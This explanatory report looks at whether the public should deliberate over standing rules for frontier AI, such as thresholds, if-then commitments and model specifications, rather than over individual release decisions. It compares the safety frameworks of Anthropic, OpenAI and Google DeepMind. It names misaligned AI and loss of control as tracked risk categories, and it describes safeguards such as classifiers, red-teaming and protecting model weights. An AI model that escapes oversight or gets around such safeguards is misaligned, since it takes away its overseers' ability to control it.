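# Public deliberation over standing rules for AI instead of individual release decisions

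## What does it mean to deliberate over rules rather than decisions?

A standing rule is one that people agree on before the cases it governs arise and then apply to each case. Speed limits and building codes are examples. In artificial intelligence (AI), the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier developers, have been writing standing rules for themselves since 2023. Some of these rules set how dangerous a model may become before the developer has to add safeguards or withhold it. Others describe how a model should behave with the people who use it.

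A developer often has only days or weeks to decide whether to train, deploy or restrict a particular model, but a citizens' assembly or a public consultation takes months. Public deliberation over standing rules is a proposed solution. Members of the public would settle a rule in advance, with time to learn and argue, and the developer would apply it quickly when a new model is ready.

### The difference in speed

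A citizens' assembly can take longer to report than an AI developer takes to announce its next model. In November 2025, forty residents of French-speaking Switzerland met over two weekends for an assembly on AI hosted by EPFL, the federal technology institute in Lausanne. The final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), came out in February. Anthropic, one of the leading American developers, released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* page. By 24 February, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April, 61 days after announcing Opus 4.6, the company published Mythos Preview's test results in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and opened the model only to a small number of partners. An assembly that first met on the day Opus 4.6 came out and followed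 the Swiss timetable would have reported in May, a month after Anthropic had settled who could use Mythos Preview.

One decision along the way was even quicker. Before letting its staff use the new model widely, Anthropic set aside 24 hours to review whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never held such a review before.

The Swiss organisers were not unusually slow. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reviewed deliberative processes for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They found that about half of the processes with a known preparation time needed twelve weeks or more before the first meeting. The meetings took 3.7 full days on average, spread over 6.6 weeks. Twelve weeks of preparation plus 6.6 weeks of meetings is more than four months, not counting the time to write up the result.

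Release decisions are poorly suited to public deliberation, and lack of time is only part of the reason. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reproduce a Kettering Foundation checklist on which issues suit deliberation. It excludes issues that require an immediate response, need only a yes or a no, or are solely technical. "Should this company release this model next week?" is excluded on at least the first two grounds. "How much extra risk of a biological attack should a society accept in return for a useful product?" is much closer to what the checklist recommends, a choice that somebody has to make and that has no clear right answer. So there is a case for asking the public to deliberate over rules instead of release decisions, even if assemblies could meet overnight.

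One could instead slow AI developers down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues for this mainly on safety grounds, and adds that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of these developers, but the limits the essay proposes depend on coordination among companies and, for some measures, on help from governments. Software could also speed up deliberation. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, mentions a Google DeepMind system designed to help groups find common ground. Either approach would narrow the gap between how fast development and deliberation move, and either could work alongside standing rules.

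### Four kinds of standing rule

The simplest standing rule is a threshold, a line beyond which an activity counts as too dangerous. A risk threshold limits the expected harm or the chance of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, take their examples from older industries. Under American aviation guidance, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. They sketch a similar rule for AI, that a system must not add more than Y percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing X amount of economic damage. A capability threshold is defined by what a model can do. One of Anthropic's, for instance, is the point where AI compresses two years of progress in AI research into one.

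Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much harm would be too much. But nobody can yet reliably estimate the risk from an AI model, while testers can at least examine its abilities. They therefore advise companies to set the risk threshold first, use it to work out the capability threshold, and rely mainly on the capability threshold when making decisions. Citizens have as good a claim as anyone to say how much risk is acceptable, but working out which abilities would produce that much risk is a job for specialists. If the public deliberates only over capability thresholds, someone else may already have decided how much risk to accept, which is the question the public was best placed to answer.

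Under an if-then commitment, if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place or delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out this general form in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His example is a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. The developer must then ensure that consumers cannot easily get such help from it.

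A release criterion is a condition that a model must meet before the developer makes it available. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The same sentence can be both a release criterion and an if-then commitment, but an if-then commitment may take effect well before release. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model.

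A model specification is a document that describes how a model should behave, and developers use it in training and evaluation. Anthropic calls its own a constitution. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) illustrates the company's version with two requests. If a user wants help making a bomb, the model should keep to a safety boundary that neither users nor outside software developers can lift. If a user wants a comic insult, the model should generally supply one, even though its default is to avoid abuse. The model applies such rules in the few seconds it takes to reply. The public cannot deliberate over each answer, so any public influence must come earlier.

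Developers usually put their thresholds, if-then commitments and release criteria into one document, a frontier safety framework, which covers severe risks such as biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies agreed to set out the thresholds at which such risks would become intolerable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the twelve frameworks that companies had published. The model specification is normally a separate document, which OpenAI describes as complementary to its framework. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers dangerous capabilities and the safeguards they require, while its Model Spec covers how its models behave across the full range of ordinary use.

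### Mini-publics, polls and consultations

Consulting "the public" can mean several things. In an opinion poll, a sample of people say what they currently think. In an open consultation, anyone with an interest can send in their views. A mini-public is a group drawn by lot to mirror a population. Its members learn about an issue, discuss it and make recommendations. Citizens' assemblies and citizens' juries are mini-publics.

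*Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) says that polls and consultations collect opinions as they stand, whereas a mini-public is meant to produce considered opinions, after people have been able to gain information, weigh evidence and think about the implications for their shared values. Choosing participants by lot also keeps the people keenest to attend from filling the room. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that open invitations tend to attract people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban, and that advocacy groups and others with a direct stake often dominate. An open invitation to discuss the release of AI models would probably draw many companies and campaigners.

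The Swiss exercise included both a poll and a mini-public. When the organisers asked 734 residents who should bear the main responsibility for governing AI, 27% replied that they did not know. Only the Swiss government, at 31%, was a more common answer. These results give little guidance to anyone who has to draft a rule. For the mini-public, the organisers drew forty assembly members by lot from willing respondents. The members questioned experts and agreed the wording of twenty proposals. On average, they reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the beginning. This suggests that a survey beforehand would not have captured their final views, though it does not prove that those views were better.

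A mini-public of forty people is too small to measure opinion precisely. People chosen by lottery can also decline to take part, and only about a quarter of the Swiss respondents offered to give up four days.

The deliberative poll lies between the two forms. Organisers survey a random sample, bring its members together for briefing and discussion, and then survey them again to find what percentage hold each view once informed. Farrell and colleagues insist that a mini-public should go further and reach a collective recommendation, with reasons. This difference matters for standing rules because percentages leave the drafter much more discretion than an agreed text does.

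### Five steps from a public judgment to a revised rule

Carried through in full, the strategy runs as follows.

1. The public forms a judgment about what is acceptable.
2. Drafters turn that judgment into text.
3. Testers compare evidence about a particular model with the text.
4. Somebody interprets the result and decides what the rule requires.
5. Somebody later revises the rule in the light of experience.

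Suppose a mini-public concludes that no company should offer a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to build a biological weapon. The drafters have to define "much easier". Karnofsky's wording for a similar rule, that the model would give a malicious actor a "substantial chance" of success, is clearer but still leaves room for argument. The testers cannot let volunteers build a weapon, so they use safer tests, perhaps laboratory exercises with a harmless organism or written questions about biology. Say the model does very well on the written questions but is only moderately helpful in the laboratory. Somebody then has to decide, before the planned release date, whether it has crossed the line. A year later, the company finds that it can no longer use its written questions to distinguish between strong models, and it rewrites the rule.

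The public's judgment can get lost at each of these points, starting with drafting. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that nearly all deliberative processes are advisory, so the body that commissions one can reject its recommendations. In three quarters of the 55 cases with data, though, the authorities carried out more than half of what citizens had recommended. But those were public authorities, which answer to voters, unlike a company that commissions a panel.

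Interpreting a rule can also be difficult. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview against its threshold of two years' progress in one, it concluded that the model fell short, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The wording of the threshold could not settle the question, so Anthropic had to make the judgment about its own model.

Revising the rules raises the problem of speed again. OpenAI says it usually writes its Model Spec to describe behaviour zero to three months ahead, and adds rules as new products and abilities appear. Few assemblies could be ready in that time. The public might do better to settle principles that change slowly and leave the detailed clauses to the developer, though someone would then have to check that each new clause is consistent with the principles.

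Most of the rules now in force for frontier models began at the second step, with developers writing the text themselves. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on whether companies consult the public, or seek guidance from regulators, when deciding how much risk to tolerate. Eleven scored zero, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for references to outside research and to information from industry forums, neither of which is public consultation in the ordinary sense. The scores cover only what companies put in their frameworks, so some may have consulted without mentioning it. Even so, the apparent lack of consultation is hard to reconcile with the view of Koessler and colleagues that regulators, not companies, are the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still treats the definition of acceptable risk as unsolved,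 and lists affected members of the public among those who should work on it.

The public has participated more in making rules about how models behave. Siu, whose laboratory at Stanford University runs deliberative polls, describes two forums with Meta where 1,500 people from six countries discussed AI chatbots and agents. Siu also describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project gathered about 1,000 people to draft principles for an AI model. OpenAI says that public feedback has led to many changes in its Model Spec, although its own staff approve the final text.

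Evidence for the whole strategy therefore has to be drawn from several sources. The public exercises on model behaviour mostly concern the first two steps, and the developers' safety frameworks mostly concern the other three. Longer-term evidence of what happens to a rule after citizens have helped to set it has to come from outside AI, from the rationing of medical care.

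## How does an if-then commitment produce a decision?

Once a developer has made an if-then commitment, its staff only have to check whether a model that is ready has the dangerous ability and whether the promised protection is in place.

### From one company's policy to a general form

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. It was the first such policy from any company, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic sorted its models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of American laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Higher levels required stricter protection, and Anthropic promised to pause if the protection was not ready. It narrowed that promise in 2026. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its own in May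 2024.

In May 2024, the sixteen companies at the Seoul summit signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and describe what they would do if a model came too close. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They were to define the thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate. Under another clause, they were to explain how, if at all, they involve the public. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later listed Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia among the companies that had published policies.

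In a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued that if-then commitments are appealing partly because people can agree on them while disagreeing about the future. People who expect dangerous models soon will expect such a commitment to produce real safeguards soon, while those who expect them late or never can accept it because they expect it to require little more than some testing.

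### The parts of a commitment

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. It begins with a threat model, an account of how the harm would happen. Few people have the expertise to make such a weapon, and fewer still want to. An expert could probably coach a novice remotely, with pictures and video, but a would-be terrorist rarely has a willing expert to call. A capable enough AI model could take the expert's place for anyone with access to it. The threat also depends on things other than AI. If governments controlled key materials tightly enough, even very good advice might not let someone make a weapon.

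The capability threshold turns this account into a description of a model. In Karnofsky's version, a model crosses the threshold if it can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. According to the notes, the actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10%. Karnofsky leaves "catastrophically damaging" open but cites the COVID-19 pandemic, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point. Science alone cannot determine any of these figures. Someone who would tolerate only a 1% chance of the actor succeeding would have to set a lower threshold, and developers would then have to add safeguards to weaker models.

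The next step is to gather evidence on whether the trigger has been met. The ideal experiment would give novices some equipment and the model, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Laboratory exercises with a harmless organism come closest, but they are still slow and expensive. Karnofsky also suggests having a human expert play a future AI model and advise volunteers by text message. Testers could use the transcripts to see where advice helps most and to build quicker tests.

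When Karnofsky wrote, developers tested models mostly with written questions. Answering them is much easier than coaching someone through building a weapon, so a low score is good evidence that a model is below the threshold. A high score is weaker evidence that the model is above it, because coaching takes more than answering questions. A low score can therefore be enough to clear a model for release, but once models score high, the developer needs harder tests or has to act without knowing whether the threshold has been crossed. Many commitments also include a buffer, so that the developer acts when a model gets close to the threshold. Google DeepMind, for instance, sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning that a model may reach a dangerous level before its next full assessment.

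Karnofsky's example requires two safeguards. The developer may offer the model only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The first safeguard depends on the second because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone who has the weights can undo that training. A developer therefore could not publish the weights of a model above this threshold.

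The safeguards need tests too. A "red team" tries to trick the model into giving harmful advice, and certifies the protection only if every attempt fails. For security, RAND, an American research institute, has published guidelines that grade defences by the kind of attacker they can withstand. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the company now asks for somewhat more than RAND's second level where it is worried about misuse, adding measures against insiders and well-funded criminal or terrorist groups.

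If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not deploy the model or even store it. In practice, Karnofsky says, the developer would probably have to pause further development as soon as a model showed signs of approaching the threshold. This gives the developer a reason to start work on the safeguards early. A developer that expects dangerous models in two years can work out what it needs to build by then and whom it needs to hire.

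If-then commitments suit only some risks. Karnofsky thinks they work best where prevention is possible and important, and work badly for harm that builds up through many small incidents. OpenAI similarly limits full tracking under its framework to risks that are plausible, measurable, new and severe, and whose harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People worried mainly about slower or smaller harms would find little about them in these rules.

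### Three frameworks compared

The table below compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, but the company was still applying it to a new model in September 2026.

| Developer and level | Risk categories | Before internal use | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
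| Anthropic: weapons thresholds | Known chemical and biological weapons; novel ones | ASL-3 security controls | ASL-3 safeguards against misuse, covering more kinds of use for novel weapons |
| Anthropic: other thresholds | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research and development | No fixed condition; Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in use poses significantly more of these risks | A published risk analysis if the model is significantly more capable |
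| OpenAI: High | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Security controls; for cybersecurity, also safeguards against misaligned behaviour before large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity |
| OpenAI: Critical | The same three | A halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
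| Google DeepMind: Tracked Capability Level | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; AI research and misalignment | Adequate security; for AI research and misalignment, acceptable remaining risk before high-risk use | Adequate security and acceptable remaining risk |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Level | The same weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research | Adequate security; for AI research, acceptable remaining risk before high-risk use | Adequate security and acceptable remaining risk, with a written safety case |

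Anthropic no longer assigns future models to numbered safety levels. It found lists of required controls too rigid, and now uses "ASL-3" only for protections it already has. Its document also separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations if other companies don't. For a model above its automated-research threshold, Anthropic commits to delay only if it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or if all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures that it has yet to match.

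Google DeepMind's conditions depend heavily on what counts as "acceptable" risk. When judging the remaining risk of a release, the company may consider whether similar models with few safeguards are already available, since its own model would then add little danger. OpenAI's rule at the Critical level is the bluntest of the three because its default is to halt until the company has done something specific.

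The companies also set similar thresholds at very different levels. OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires only a doubling of the pace, as long as automation plausibly accounts for much of it and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that gain in one year. Doubling each researcher's output might achieve much less.

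Anthropic's threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, and crossing it has milder consequences. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had seen in current ones. The rule allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects. METR had already examined the company's evidence on the models it had in mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold.

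Meeting the threshold triggered plans for better security, fuller logging of AI development and reports open to outside review, but it did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop anything. The company did pause the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security measures could keep up, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic's policy lets it pause whenever it sees fit, so a reader could not have predicted the pause from the threshold alone.

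OpenAI first made serious use of its Critical level in August 2026. After testing an unreleased model called Astra for a few days, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical abilities in cybersecurity. The next day, its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced tighter security and a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the stricter standards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) followed on 18 August. By then OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, 25 days after the company announced its first precautions.

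Some training of Astra continued in August under the new controls, even though the framework calls for a halt at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI could answer that it only suspected that Astra had reached that level, or that the new controls were the safeguards. The framework does not clearly settle either point. At the end of September, according to OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

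### Anthropic's ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic had faced a similar doubt fifteen months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, although it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them.

The relevant threshold was close to Karnofsky's. It described a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Anthropic concentrated on biology. In one trial, it gave volunteers up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Those who used Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet, according to the system card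 Anthropic published with the model. Anthropic also gave the model written virology problems and had specialists probe it.

Writing a good plan is still far from building a weapon, and Anthropic did not conclude that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It said that it had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model but could no longer do so, and that a firm answer would take more study. It called the activation precautionary and provisional.

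Anthropic could act on this doubt because it had changed its policy seven months earlier. The 2023 version relied on tests that the company had specified in advance. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced them with a requirement to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, partly because fixed tests might miss new risks and its best tests kept changing. If it could not make that case, it had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If the policy had required proof of danger before any new safeguard applied, Anthropic could have released Opus 4 with its old protections and kept testing.

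The safeguards were largely ready. In October 2024, on a policy page that Anthropic (2026) still maintains, the company had described four planned layers of protection against misuse:

- controls on who could use a model with fewer restrictions;
- classifiers, which are separate AI systems that screen requests and answers as they pass;
- slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards;
- a procedure for finding and fixing new ways around the rules.

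The version that Anthropic activated used classifiers to block a narrow range of material on these weapons. The company also paid outsiders to report weaknesses. It protected the model weights with more than a hundred security controls, including a requirement that two people approve access and a limit on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Model weights are very large files, so the limit gives the security team more time to notice a theft.

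Anthropic activated the safeguards twenty months after its first policy and seven months after the published plan. Building and testing them took much of that time. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic as saying that several of its teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Because it started early, Anthropic could settle its doubt about Opus 4 by switching on protections it had already built, without holding the model back for further study.

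Anthropic had also changed the rule shortly before applying it, in a version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release. The new version no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger was large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its safeguards than through theft. That argument fits the threat model, but the company was still deciding what its security had to achieve just before the requirement applied.

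The text agreed in advance identified the danger that Anthropic had to test for, placed the burden of proof on the company and ruled out releasing Opus 4 with the old safeguards unless the company could meet that burden. It also gave the teams that built the safeguards a target. Anthropic called the activation provisional, but the policy in force in late 2026 still commits the company to keep protections at least as strong for models that could help people make known chemical or biological weapons.

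Anthropic still had to judge how much help was "significant", how far a written plan could serve as a proxy for an actual weapon, and whether its classifiers were hard enough to get around. It released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, on the same day and decided that it did not need ASL-3. In the planning trial, volunteers who used Sonnet 4 scored about 1.7 times as high as those with only the internet, compared with about 2.5 times for Opus 4. Anthropic also considered other tests, but its policy contained no number that put Sonnet 4 below the threshold and left Opus 4 in doubt.

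## When is a rule settled in advance better than a fresh judgment?

Anthropic could have used a number in its policy to define "significant" help with a weapon. Whether that would have been wise depends on how often the question comes up, how similar the cases are, and how long the number would remain reasonable.

### Paying once or paying every time

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares two kinds of legal command. A rule, such as a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour, has its content settled before anyone acts. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, gets much of its content afterwards, when a court decides what was reasonable. Rules usually take more effort to create, because somebody has to work out the right answer in advance. They usually take less effort to use, because drivers don't have to guess what a court would accept and the court doesn't have to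 decide what was reasonable.

A detailed rule is worth writing when many similar cases are expected. Suppose it takes 60 more working days to write than a vague standard, and saves 20 days of argument each time someone applies it. The rule makes up the extra time by the third case and saves time overall from the fourth. If there will be only one case, or if the cases vary so much that the rule settles few of them, it takes less time to adopt the standard and judge cases as they arise. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) observe in *The Calculus of Consent* that people adopt rules for many day-to-day choices to save the effort of deciding each one.

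Settling a rule in advance may save a developer time when it is scarcest, even though frontier AI's few developers and few major releases seem to favour standards. A company may easily spare a month to work on a rule long before any release, whereas a week of argument over what "reasonable safeguards" means could use up most of the time it has to make a release decision. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to act on a rule when they can easily find out what it requires. A bare duty to take reasonable care would have given the teams that built Anthropic's ASL-3 protections less to work towards.

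Kaplow also separates the timing of a command from its level of detail. A lawmaker can write a rule in advance with many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard by looking at one or two facts. So a rule that catches harmless cases or misses dangerous ones may need more detail, although that won't help with a danger nobody has thought of.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

The economists Buchanan and Tullock offer another reason to settle rules early. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book, they ask what share of a group should have to agree before the group acts. As the share rises, each member faces less risk that the others will impose something harmful, and under unanimity that risk disappears. But agreement also becomes harder to reach, especially near unanimity, when any one member can hold out for better terms. A rational member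 prefers the share that minimizes the sum of the expected harm from others' decisions and the expected effort of reaching agreement, and wants a larger share for decisions that could do severe damage. On this reasoning, people would want broad agreement on how much danger an AI model should be allowed to pose. They might accept the delay once, for a rule that covers many models, but not for every release.

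In the same chapter, Buchanan and Tullock also argue that people agree more readily on general rules than on the later choices they make under them. They compare this to players discussing the rules of a game. No player knows which rules will help them in a particular round, so all of them have reason to pick rules that make a good game for the average player. Similarly, citizens choosing a constitution cannot tell whether they will win or lose later disputes, so self-interest leads them towards rules that work well for everyone. In 1971, the philosopher John Rawls used a similar idea to derive principles of justice, asking what people would accept if they did not know their own place in society. Rawls treats this ignorance as a thought experiment, but Buchanan and Tullock think that people choosing a constitution really are uncertain about how its rules will affect them.

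Frontier developers have much less of this uncertainty. Buchanan and Tullock list six conditions that must all hold before a self-interested person would back a partisan rule, and a developer negotiating over a capability threshold could easily meet four of them. It can foresee the issue, which is the release of its next few models. It can often predict from early test results what a proposed threshold would require. It may dislike that outcome, and it can name an alternative it would prefer, such as a higher threshold or an escape clause.

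The other two conditions are harder to meet. The developer must gain more from the partisan rule than it loses in other cases, including unforeseen ones. For example, a leading company that weakens a shared threshold today also weakens it for rivals that may overtake it. Everyone else must also agree to the rule, and Buchanan and Tullock expect them to refuse.

A company that writes its own framework needs nobody else's agreement. Buchanan and Tullock call a person in that position a "constitutional dictator", and think that even a dictator might choose fair rules because he can't foresee how they will affect him. But a developer only has to foresee its next release to benefit from a rule that favors it. Anthropic relaxed its security requirement on insiders eight days before it released Opus 4. Its reasons may have been sound, but it knew which model the change would affect. Buchanan and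 Tullock also think their theory has little relevance where one coalition starts with a clear advantage.

Their argument therefore supports involving the public more than it supports trusting rules that developers write for themselves. Most people in a group chosen by lot would not know how a particular threshold would affect them, though a programmer or an investor might have a fair idea. The argument also favours setting rules early. In 2023, no model was near the weapons thresholds, so companies had less reason to argue over exactly where to set them. Karnofsky points out that people with opposite forecasts can accept the same if-then commitment, but this kind of agreement is less secure. Each side accepts because it thinks it knows what will happen, and the side that turns out to be wrong may want to renegotiate.

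### Collingridge's dilemma

Acting early means acting with less knowledge. David Collingridge made this the central problem of *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes the book's best-known line, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. Croy's *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Now the harm is easy to see, but so much else depends on the car that it is hard to change.

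AI developers face the same difficulty over a much shorter period. People often learn what a system can do only after its developer has trained or even deployed it, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. An assembly that set rules before then would be making them for abilities nobody had seen.

Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and cost little to undo. For a standing rule, this might mean a fixed review date and a simple procedure for amendment. Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much of it is worth paying for. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Croy also thinks Collingridge gives no guidance on when a technology counts as new, and exaggerates how ignorant people are. People in 1990 could not predict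 every effect of electric cars, but they could forecast them far better than anyone in 1908 could have forecast the effects of the motor car.

Experience with other technologies suggests that the dilemma is worse in some fields than others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators mostly caught up with new technologies that did harm in familiar ways, such as by releasing known pollutants. They also did well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where engineers could build precaution into the equipment and operating routines. They had more trouble when scientists first had to discover how a technology did harm, as with the gases that damage the ozone layer. Parson also considers broad, weakly defined technologies, including AI, hard to manage.

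Some AI rules are easier to settle in advance than others. A threshold for biological weapons concerns a fairly familiar route to harm, since a new model does not change how a pathogen spreads. But a threshold for automated AI research concerns a process that nobody has observed from start to finish. If Parson is right, the public could be more confident that a rule about biological weapons would last than one about automated research.

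Parson recommends adopting some controls before the evidence is complete, provided that regulators can later tighten, loosen or redirect them. Parson would also give more authority to technically competent bodies, and accepts that this moves some power away from democratic bodies. This is awkward for public deliberation, because a rule that experts can easily correct will adapt better to new evidence, but less of what the public decided may survive.

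### How many decisions can one rule govern?

The following model is this report's own illustration and does not come from the literature:

Decisions governed = q(L − D)/T

Suppose deliberation over a rule takes D months, and the rule stays fit for use until L months after deliberation starts. The rule is then available for L − D months. If a decision falls due every T months, (L − D)/T decisions fall due in that time, and the rule settles a fraction q of them.

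Suppose that deliberation takes six months, a decision falls due every two months, and the rule settles two-thirds of cases. If the rule stays suitable for 18 months from the start of deliberation, it can be used for 12 months, during which six decisions fall due and it settles four. If it stays suitable for only nine months, it can be used for three months and settles one decision. Halving the time the rule stays suitable cuts the number of decisions it settles by three-quarters, because deliberation still takes six months.

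| Case | L | D | T | q | Decisions governed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer-lived rule | 18 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 | 4 |
| Shorter-lived rule | 9 | 6 | 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Shorter-lived rule, faster deliberation | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| AI development at twice the speed | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Broad principle | 48 | 6 | 2 | 1/4 | About 5 |

Six months is a reasonable figure for deliberation, given the OECD's findings on preparation and meetings, and two months matches the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The rules' lifetimes are guesses. If a detailed rule has to settle three cases to save as much work as it took to draft, as in the example of the 60 working days, the 18-month rule saves enough work but the nine-month rule does not.

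If AI development becomes s times as fast while citizens deliberate at their old pace, L and T in the model both shrink by a factor of s. The formula becomes q(L − sD)/T, as if deliberation took s times as long. The rule that governed four decisions governs two if development doubles in speed and none if it triples.

Moving deliberation earlier thus spares developers a long wait at decision time, but the strategy depends on how long rules last, which nobody knows in advance. The model is also crude because real rules usually go out of date gradually, and some decisions matter far more than others. A rule that governed only one decision would still be worth having if it kept a developer from releasing an AI model that could help someone start a pandemic.

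A broad principle lasts longer than a detailed rule but settles fewer cases. In the last row of the table, the principle stays suitable for four years and settles a quarter of the 21 decisions that fall due, or about five. That is more than either of the detailed rules settles, but somebody has to use their own judgment in the other 16.

### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, mostly at GovAI, 2024) proposes a way to handle this trade-off in law. Governments would begin with broad duties, such as a duty to reduce the risks from frontier AI to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent auditors would closely monitor how developers carried out these duties. This oversight might include requiring a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough) before each deployment, or even placing officials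 in the companies' offices. Meanwhile, governments would build their own expertise and replace many of the broad duties with specific rules as good practice emerged.

Some requirements could become specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues think a regulator could already list the kinds of information developers must report. They would set only general requirements for preventing misuse, because the best techniques are still changing.

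Their proposal explicitly assumes that the risks are poorly understood, that developers are best placed to invent safety measures, and that regulators can judge a company's work more easily than they can write detailed instructions for it. They also expect the few large companies at the frontier to cope with some legal uncertainty. They accept that the case for rules would be stronger if effective measures already existed and lawmakers could describe them. They concede that the gap between developers' interests and the public's could be an argument for either principles or rules, because a company may read a principle in its own favour but may also game a precise rule, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions.

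American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction, starting with specific requirements and moving towards principles from the 1990s, after the rules had failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and had come to seem too burdensome. Schuett and colleagues point out that nuclear regulators initially knew more than the industry did, whereas AI regulators know less.

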